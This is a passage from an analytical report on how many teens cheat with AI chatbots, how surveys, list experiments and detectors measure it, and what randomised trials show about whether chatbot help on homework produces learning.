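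Blocking AI tools doesn't stop every student either. Among teens in the Common Sense survey who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had encountered an AI tool blocked on their school's network or devices, and 59% of those teens had switched to a personal device. That is about 26% of all teens who use AI for schoolwork (44% × 59%). Not all of them were necessarily breaking a rule, because a school can block ChatGPT on its own laptops without forbidding students to use it at home.

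A total ban is also becoming hard to obey. Schwartz writes that Google has told large school districts, including Los Angeles, that it can't keep AI summaries from appearing at the top of search results. Under a strict reading of "no AI", an ordinary web search can break the rule. Schwartz wants schools to block the summaries and general-purpose chatbots for all students through high school. That would at least be consistent, but schools don't have all the controls they would need.

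### Fear of being accused

In RAND's survey, 64% of high school students said they worried about someone accusing them of using AI to cheat. The question, as Education Week reported it, didn't specify false accusations, so the 64% presumably includes some students who had cheated and feared that a teacher would notice.

Many others have reason to worry even if they are trying to follow the rules. A student who doesn't know the rule can't be sure she has kept it, and one who asked ChatGPT to improve a paragraph may wonder whether her school would call that cheating. High schoolers were more likely than middle schoolers to say that the rules depend on the teacher and that their teachers check for AI use. Prothero attributes high schoolers' greater worry to these differences, which is a reasonable guess, although older students also use AI more and have college applications at stake. Among college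 students, 86% thought their teachers were checking for AI use.

### Rules that name the task

Robb advised schools to say clearly when students may use AI, and gave Education Week examples of rules for particular assignments. A teacher could forbid AI entirely, allow it for finding sources, or let students use it to write a counterargument that they then argue against. RAND also recommends that principals and district leaders tell students explicitly when they can and cannot use AI, and that teachers ask students for ideas about productive uses.

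For the garden problem, a rule of this kind might be: "You may ask a chatbot to explain a similar problem, but set up and solve this one yourself." It permits the worked example and rules out both copying and the step-by-step help that Robb's son got. It also makes clear that setting up the equation is part of the assignment, which a general ban doesn't. It doesn't cover asking a chatbot to check the answer, so a careful teacher would need to add a sentence about that. Writing such rules for every assignment is a lot of work, and a teacher would still have trouble finding out who had followed them.

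Some teachers change the homework instead. Toppo (2026) describes Al Rabanera, who teaches math in Fullerton, California, to students trying to earn enough credits to graduate. Rabanera tells each new class that he knows they use AI, and he has stopped sending home problems they can copy straight into a chatbot.

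## Other ways of measuring cheating with AI

The simplest alternative is to ask teens about themselves instead of their classmates. Few teens want to admit to "cheating", and they disagree about what counts, so the better surveys ask about specific acts.

### Copied answers and whole papers

Common Sense Media and NORC took this approach in a survey from 30 April to 14 May 2026. They asked the 665 teens who used AI for schoolwork how they used it, and teens could choose every answer that applied. The last column below converts each result to a share of all 1,017 teens by multiplying it by 70%, the share who use AI for schoolwork, and rounding halves down.

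| How teens use AI for schoolwork | AI users (%) | All teens (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Get an answer and use it as it is | 25 | 17 |
| Get an answer and rewrite it to sound like themselves | 31 | 22 |
| Get an answer and fix it from their own knowledge | 35 | 24 |
| **Any of the three above** | **63** | **44** |
| Brainstorm or work out how to start | 45 | 31 |
| Check an answer after finishing | 43 | 30 |
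| Get feedback on an answer they wrote first | 40 | 28 |
| **Any of these other three** | **77** | **54** |

About one teen in six sometimes uses an AI answer unchanged. The margin of error on that figure is roughly 3 points, if the survey's published margin of 4.3 points is right. The published margin depends partly on a statistical model, because 335 of the teens came from a volunteer panel and 682 from NORC's randomly selected panel.

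The first three rows add up to 91%, but only 63% of users chose any of them, so many teens chose more than one. A teen might copy a definition, reword a paragraph and correct a chatbot's algebra in the same week. Because the 25% who copy answers and the 31% who reword them may overlap, the share of AI users who do either is somewhere between 31%, if everyone who copies also rewords, and 56%, if nobody does both.

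Using an answer unchanged isn't always against the rules. The survey covered work in class as well as at home, and a teacher might ask students to put a question to a chatbot and bring in the reply. Rewording an answer "to sound like me" is arguably more suspicious, since it suggests the teen wants someone to think she wrote it, but she could also be putting an explanation into her own words for her notes.

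The question also didn't cover how often teens do these things. When they get stuck on schoolwork, 65% of all teens first try to solve the problem themselves or ask another person, while 10% first use an AI tool and 12% a web search with an AI summary. Many of the teens who copy answers therefore probably don't do so every night.

Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), the press release for the survey, says that nearly two-thirds of users offload critical thinking to AI. That total includes teens who corrected the AI's answer, which takes some thinking.

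Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's Graduate School of Education, has asked high school students whether they had used AI to complete a whole paper. In both the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, about one in ten said they had, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles report in Kappan, an education magazine. In 2024–25, 49% said they had used it to generate ideas and 40% to revise or improve their work.

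Lee, Pope and Miles write as if one paper in ten were fully AI-generated, which doesn't follow from one student in ten having AI write a paper. If each of those students had AI write one paper in five, only 2% of papers would be AI-written.

Using AI on a test is more clearly cheating than using it for other schoolwork, because students usually know that they are supposed to take tests alone. In *Cell Phone Ban in Schools and AI Cheating*, Davis (2026) reports that the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, found that one in four students had used AI on a test. Davis's wording does not make clear whether that is a share of all the students surveyed or only of those at schools with a full phone ban, so the figure is best treated as rough.

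In the same research, just over three-quarters of high school students reported misusing technology during school hours (Modan, 2026, *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours*). This larger figure is easier to misuse because it covers much more than cheating with AI.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Lee and Pope already had survey data on cheating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Cheating in the age of generative AI*, Lee, Pope and colleagues (2024) compared anonymous answers from three high schools before and after the release, and found that cheating had stayed about the same. An early account of the research, *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), mentioned a possible slight decrease. Comparing the same schools makes sense because schools differ so much from one another, but three schools can't represent the country.

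The larger Challenge Success database gives rates for one behaviour, paraphrasing or copying a few sentences from a source without credit in the past month. In 2019, between 21% and 30.1% of students said they had done this, depending on whether they attended a private, public or charter school. In 2023 the range was 24.8% to 31.2%. The difference does not look like a surge, and the Kappan article calls it "noise". The bottom of the range rose by nearly four points, which may be more than chance if thousands of students answered, but a change in which schools took part could easily produce it.

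Pew found that only 13% of US teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork by the autumn of 2023, so it was too early for the chatbot to have changed most students' habits.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a later survey of 4,354 students at six schools, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. They concluded in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating. The paper came out in February 2026, but it describes students in roughly the spring of 2024, when the share of teens using chatbots for schoolwork was still well below Pew's 54%.

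The share of students who cheat can also stay steady while those students cheat more often. Research cited in the Kappan article found that more than 80% of high school students cheated in some way long before chatbots existed. A girl who used to copy a friend's chemistry homework four times a month might now copy from a chatbot twice a month. Those two times could replace some of her copying from the friend or add to it, but a survey that measures only whether students have cheated would count her once either way.

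Challenge Success has since published averages of how often students cheat in each way, which suit this question better. In the winter of 2024 it began asking how often students had used a chatbot as an unauthorised aid on a test, quiz or assignment. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares three rounds of answers, the last from the autumn of 2025. Unauthorised AI use rose slightly, while working together when told to work alone became less common. Copying someone else's homework also declined, but by less. Most other kinds of cheating hardly changed.

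Chatbots seem to be replacing copying from friends, as Challenge Success suggests, but averages can't show whether the same students switched from one to the other. The rounds also differ greatly in size (13,524 students, then 22,460, then 6,499), so they probably cover different schools. The last round includes only answers from autumn, when students may have had fewer big assignments to cheat on. The series starts more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it misses the period when cheating with chatbots first rose from zero.

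Chatbots may also be replacing help that nobody counted as cheating. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Pope said that teachers could never be sure whether a parent or tutor had helped with an assignment, and that students in focus groups wondered why ChatGPT couldn't be another resource. If a student who used to ask a parent about an essay now asks a chatbot the teacher has banned, surveys will record new cheating even though the student gets the same amount of help.

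On this evidence, AI had changed how students cheat more than how often they cheat, at least until late 2025 and at the schools Challenge Success surveys. The evidence relies on students reporting their own cheating honestly, but consistent under-reporting would distort estimates of how common cheating is more than estimates of how it has changed over time.

### Counting cheats without a confession

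A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without any of them having to admit it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One gets a short list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

Nguyen and Goto used the method with undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. Their short list had four statements, such as having earned the highest grade in a subject and intending to take summer courses. The longer list added a fifth, about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. The students with the short list agreed with 1.821 statements on average, and those with the longer list agreed with 2.058. For every 1,000 students, that is 1,821 statements in one group and 2,058 in the other. Random assignment should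 make the groups alike in every other way, so the extra 237 must come from the cheating statement:

share who cheated = 2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237, or 23.7%.

Nguyen and Goto also put the question directly to the students who had seen only the short list, and 9.6% of them admitted cheating.

The estimate works only if students count honestly and if adding the cheating statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It is also imprecise because chance differences between the two groups' answers to the harmless statements affect the result. The 23.7% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 37%. The researchers would have needed more than 20,000 students, instead of 924, to match the precision of the direct question.

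This problem can be severe in small subgroups. Among students in their first two years, the estimate was 30.1% for men and 40.1 points lower for women, or about minus 10%, which is impossible. This is better read as a reason not to trust the subgroup figures than as no proof of cheating among these women, which is how Nguyen and Goto describe it.

A second list experiment gave a similar overall result. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) surveyed British undergraduates in August 2024 through a website that pays research participants. The list method suggested that 21.9% had used AI to cheat in the past year, again with a margin of about 13 points, while 8.9% said so when asked directly.

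Lying may not explain the whole gap in Newton's results. The direct question had a third option, "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", and 9.4% of students chose it. On the list, those students would have had to either count the cheating statement or leave it out. If they all counted it, the direct figure to compare with 21.9% would be 18.3%, and hardly any concealment would be needed to explain the difference. Nguyen and Goto's question offered only yes or no, so this kind of doubt can't explain their gap in the same way.

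Newton asked students to describe what they had done, and their replies show how much they disagreed about what counts as cheating. A student with dyslexia who had AI turn research notes into a first draft called it cheating "by technicality". Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said that was not cheating. A third, who asked a chatbot questions when stuck to make sure the work was right, said it was. The list method can protect students who answer honestly, but it doesn't give them a shared definition of cheating, so Newton's 21.9% probably includes some fairly innocent behaviour and leaves out some that a strict teacher would punish.

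A much larger American study used narrower wording and found less cheating. In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov, a researcher at UC Berkeley, and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities, also using an indirect method. In an interview with Chirikov, Kapoor reports that about two-thirds of the students used generative AI and that at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. That is about 6% of all the students.

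In *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University criticise the wording of the survey question, which was about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work, knowing that this might not be allowed. They argue that it would miss a student who used AI to pick answers on a multiple-choice exam, and that this could explain why only 5% of biology students reported cheating. They also point out that the data were two years old when the study appeared. Chirikov said the survey already felt like it came "from a past life" and agreed that the numbers are conservative.

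All three studies surveyed college students, and a teen version would need a very large sample. If Pew had run a list experiment on its 1,458 teens, the margin of error would have been around 14 points, so an estimate of 20% could have meant anything from 6% to 34%.

### What a flag from a detector is worth

Detection software examines writing and estimates whether AI produced it. It appeals to teachers because it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. Newton judges from earlier research that detectors are largely accurate, but that nobody can independently verify their output and that the risk of wrongly flagging human writing as AI "seems unacceptably high".

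Even a small error rate can produce many wrong accusations, because most detectors will check far more essays written by students than by AI. A hypothetical detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of student-written ones. If a school uses it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it will flag 80 of those and 9 of the 900 written by students. Students would therefore have written about 10% of the 89 flagged essays.

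The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, all with a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays.

| Essays written by AI | Flagged essays that are innocent, if 1% of human essays are flagged | If 4% of human essays are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 25% | 4% | 13% |

So a flagged student is much less likely to be guilty in a class where hardly anyone uses AI than in one where a quarter of students do. A teacher can't work out how likely without knowing how common AI writing is in her class.

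The risk of a false flag also grows with each submission. An honest student who submits 40 pieces of work to a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.99^40) of being wrongly flagged at least once. This assumes that errors are random, but they aren't. Detectors disproportionately flag the writing of students who are still learning English, according to a 2023 study cited in the Kappan article, so those students would face a higher risk and most others a lower one. In the same article, a high school student said teachers had written up people who hadn't used AI at all.

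A plagiarism case is easier to settle than an AI case because the teacher can compare the essay with its source, and an AI-written essay has no such source. Chirikov told Kapoor that proving AI use can therefore take a lot of time, even when the suspicion is correct. Some editing tools also have AI rewriting built in, so even a correct flag for AI text may not show that the student broke a rule.

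Flags could in principle do better at measuring a whole school than at judging one student, because the errors can be subtracted if their rate is known. The share of essays written by AI is

(share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose a detector flags 5% of a school's essays and catches 80% of those written by AI. AI wrote about 5% of the essays if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays, but only about 1% if it wrongly flags 4%. Headlines about the share of student work flagged as AI are therefore hard to interpret without the detector's error rates from tests on similar students' writing.

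### What teachers and records can show

Teachers see far more student work than pollsters do, but mostly after it is finished. The studies that Newton reviews found that human markers struggle to spot essays written by ChatGPT, and that even markers who suspect AI are not confident about starting a misconduct case. Teachers can also suspect students who did not use AI, and some students have complained of false accusations.

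School staff often tell Challenge Success that students are cheating more because chatbots make it easy, but students' own answers show little overall change. Teachers may be noticing cheating that students won't admit. They may also be noticing AI cheating because it is new, while the copying between friends that it replaces was always harder to see.

Surveys of school staff tend to measure concern about cheating more than how many students cheat. In Fortune (2026), an assistant professor of school psychology describes surveying 303 educators and other school staff in Wisconsin between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and says that cheating and plagiarism were common worries. The sample included technology directors, psychologists and counsellors, many of whom presumably don't grade essays.

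Discipline records count only the cases that a school noticed, pursued and wrote down. A school with 40 recorded cases may have more cheating than a school with ten, or it may have stricter teachers. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that most states have issued AI guidance for schools but that few include concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. Schools therefore have to devise their own procedures, which makes their totals hard to compare.

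Chatbot companies have the most direct record of what students ask for, including requests that students would never mention in a survey. But a conversation about the garden problem in the previous section would show only that someone asked for the length of the sides. The company usually couldn't tell whether the person was a student, whether the teacher allowed chatbots or whether the answer ended up on the worksheet. Most surveys don't measure frequency. Usage records could help by showing how often people make homework-like requests, but estimating a rate of cheating from them would still take guesswork.

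### Where these measures agree with Pew's teens

The figures below differ mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Who | What it counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US teens, 2026 | Use an AI answer unchanged | About 17 |
| Kappan | US high school students, 2023–25 | Had AI complete a whole paper | About 10 |
| Davis | US students, published 2026 | Used AI on a test | About 25 |
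| Nguyen and Goto | Vietnamese undergraduates, 2023 | Had cheated with ChatGPT, by list experiment | 24 |
| Newton | UK undergraduates, 2024 | Cheated with AI in the past year, by list experiment | 22 |
| Kapoor | US undergraduates, 2024 | Submitted AI content as their own, by indirect method | At least 6 |

None of these figures is close to Pew's 59%, but they don't contradict it, because Pew's figure measures teens' opinions about cheating at their school. If 17% of teens use AI answers unchanged, about five students in a class of 30 do so. Most of their classmates could easily notice, and fairly say it happens often if those five do it every week.

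The study of American undergraduates that Chirikov described to Kapoor may also help explain why teens who used chatbots for schoolwork reported more cheating around them in Pew's survey than other teens did. In that study, 26% of daily AI users had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. If teens are similar, and if heavy users tend to be friends with one another, heavy users would see more cheating than their classmates do. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more, but either would have this effect.

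The evidence fits less well with the idea that AI has made students more dishonest. Cheating with chatbots can become common even if overall cheating barely increases. Pew asked only about chatbots, so a teen whose classmates switched from copying each other's worksheets to copying ChatGPT's answers would accurately report a lot of chatbot cheating.

The measures also suggest that cheating with AI is milder than many adults probably imagine. The Challenge Success surveys asked about having AI complete a whole paper, which Pew's published questions did not, and about nine in ten students did not report doing so. Some may have been lying, but for a majority to have done it, nearly half of those who didn't report it would have to be hiding it.

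## Whether chatbot help produces learning: controlled experiments

Students can learn a lot or nothing from a chatbot, whether or not they follow the rules on using it. Surveys can't show how much they learned. Even Pew's helpfulness ratings were about completing schoolwork, not learning from it.

In RAND's survey, 67% of students said that AI harms critical thinking. Among the teens in Pew's survey who expect AI to harm society, 34% named overreliance on AI or the loss of thinking skills. These worries may be justified, but a student who has used ChatGPT all year can't know how much she would have learned without it. An experiment can measure this for groups of students by giving a chatbot to some of them, chosen at random, and then testing everyone without one.

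### The Turkish math experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. A journal published the paper in 2025, and the earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results in detail.

In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

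The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. Some classes had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of full solutions. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The school places students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out.

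The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each tool to the average for students without one.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Average exam scores were low, so the 17% drop was a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A simpler comparison that the researchers had committed to in advance showed a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. The evidence that GPT Base did harm is fairly strong, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

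Students with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than those with no chatbot, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the experiment detected neither a loss nor a gain. That is disappointing for a tool that more than doubled practice scores. The result is also easy to misreport. Bastani and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT Tutor's safeguards "largely mitigated" the harm, which could suggest that some harm remained. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports only that students who used AI to study math learned less than those who didn't, which is true of GPT Base but not of GPT Tutor.

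Students misjudged the effects of both tools. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better but hadn't. The teens who told Pew that chatbots were helpful could likewise be sincere but wrong about what they had learned.

Copying seems to explain the harm. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer or pasted in the question. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice scores, as they would if students were copying its answers. But those errors had no detectable effect on students' scores on the matching exam problems, which suggests that students hadn't learned the wrong method and perhaps hadn't learned any method.

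Both tools ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Current chatbots get far more school math right, which would raise practice scores but might not help on the exam. The researchers' estimates imply that, on problems GPT-4 never got wrong, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36 points and lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, though the exam estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

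### Trials that found gains

In some other trials, students have learned more with AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont and compares it with 14 others in which students took the tests without AI. The next table shows the Middlebury result and those from the five trials with school-age learners. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. An effect of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

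| Learners and subject | What they used | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, grades 9 to 11, math | GPT Base | −0.19 |
| Turkey, grades 9 to 11, math | GPT Tutor | −0.01 |
| China, grade 10, physics | AI feedback and hints | 0.03 to 0.21, none statistically significant |
| Nigeria, secondary school, English | Chatbot practice guided by teachers | 0.24 |
| Sierra Leone, grades 7 and 8, math | Gemini's Guided Learning feature in lessons | 0.26 |
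| Ages 10 to 17, programming | A tool that writes code | −0.05, not statistically significant |
| Vermont, undergraduates, unfamiliar topics | Ordinary ChatGPT | 0.28, and 0.21 a week later |

The Sierra Leone trial is recent and large, with 1,423 students analyzed. It randomly assigned 48 classrooms to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly math lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Google's own LearnLM team ran the trial, so an independent replication would be useful. The students also used the tool in school lessons, which is very different from using it alone at home.

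*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, also reported immediate gains from AI tutoring on a math platform called Eedi. The trial's design couldn't show whether the gains lasted, and the researchers recommend following students for several months.

The Vermont students were older than the teens Pew surveyed, but they used an ordinary chatbot and chose how to use it. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Contractor and Reyes let a randomly chosen half use AI, through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. On a test immediately afterwards, the students allowed AI got about 64% of questions right, and the others got 56%. A week later, the figures were 54% and 50%.

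The first gap is probably slightly inflated because students allowed AI broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the gap there is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

These students also judged the tool's effect more accurately than the Turkish students had. Those who had been allowed AI thought it had added 3.0 points to their second score, close to the measured 3.9, while those who had not been allowed it thought it would have added 25.5 points.

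### A hint or a finished answer

How students used the chatbots could explain much of the contrast between Turkey and Vermont. The Turkish students with GPT Base mostly wanted answers, while 56% of the Vermont students who were allowed to use AI had ChatGPT explain concepts.

One of the Turkish practice problems shows why this matters. It asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically hand over the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. GPT Tutor's instructions were to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. She would have to recall that they are equal, find the slope of the first line (2/3), and write

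y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2),

which simplifies to the same equation. Either student could truthfully tell Pew that she had used a chatbot to help solve a math problem. But only the one with GPT Tutor would have practised the steps she needed for the exam.

Pew's "research a topic" covers a similar range of uses. Contractor and Reyes read the Vermont students' chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Those who used it for explanations kept most of their lead on the test. This is weak evidence, because students chose how to use ChatGPT and only about seven had it write for them.

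Stronger evidence comes from six trials that steered randomly chosen students towards using AI to learn instead of to get answers. In four, including the Turkish one, the steered students did better on later tests than students using the same tool without steering. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores, so telling teens to use chatbots responsibly may not be enough.

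Asking an ordinary chatbot for a hint isn't quite the same as using GPT Tutor, which had teachers' solutions to work from and was supposed to refuse to give the full answer however often a student asked. A teen who asks ChatGPT for a hint at home can lose patience and ask for the answer a minute later.

Better homework doesn't show that a student has learned more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a course on mathematical proof, in which 75 students got an AI support system earlier than 78 others. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.6 points, but on a midterm without AI, the students who had it averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

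None of these trials measured the effect of editing, the third task Pew asked about, separately from other uses.

### Why the pooled reviews don't settle it

At least 39 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, cover AI in education. All of them report substantial benefits. But *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026), published in Education Week in November 2026, describes a review that found such papers fatally flawed.

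*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and a sample of the studies behind them. He found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some of the studies also made unfair comparisons. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions, which is very weak evidence that the AI helped.

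Even careful studies can give a misleading average if journals mostly publish the positive ones. O'Neill found that two-thirds of calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-analysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and adjusted for this bias. The average effect shrank to 0.2 standard deviations, about a third of its original size, and the range of plausible values reached down to zero. Individual studies could be expected to find anything from a very large loss to a very large gain.

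Contractor and Reyes used stricter rules to select their 14 trials and also got an average of about 0.2. That may be a fairer average, but it still combines dental students using ChatGPT with children learning to code. Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis specialist at Northwestern University, objects to such broad questions in general. She told Barshay's readers, in effect, that asking whether AI works in education is like asking whether math education works, because the answer depends on how the teaching is done.

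In Stanford's latest review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues count 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education, up from 20 in the March 2026 edition. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, still describes the body of evidence as small, especially for American schools.

### From the classroom to homework at home

None of the trials described above randomly assigned American teens to use a chatbot for homework at home. The Turkish students worked with a teacher in the room, couldn't open other websites and took their exam in the same session. Teens at home can stop as soon as the worksheet is finished, so a chatbot may also reduce how long they practise. But it may help those who get stuck late in the evening and would otherwise give up.

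Two large studies of students' real habits suggest that lost practice time is a serious concern, although neither is an experiment. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online math platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. Fifth graders showed no detectable change.

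The researchers then looked at a supervised math placement test for college students. The odds of a correct answer on word problems had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, a fall of that size means about 53% did. The true fall could be from 2% to 44%, and the researchers couldn't tell which students had used AI.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in China for 30 months in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026). After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on it as non-users scored just as well.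 But the students chose when to start using AI, so a loss of interest in school might have led some of them both to use a chatbot and to do worse in exams.

Copying in place of practice probably harms American teens' learning too, since the harm doesn't depend on anything specific to Turkey or China. The size of the loss is much less likely to be the same, because a student who copies one worksheet a month misses far less practice than one who copies a worksheet every night. About one US teen in six sometimes uses an AI answer unchanged, but 23% of teens told Pew they get a chatbot's help with only a little of their schoolwork.
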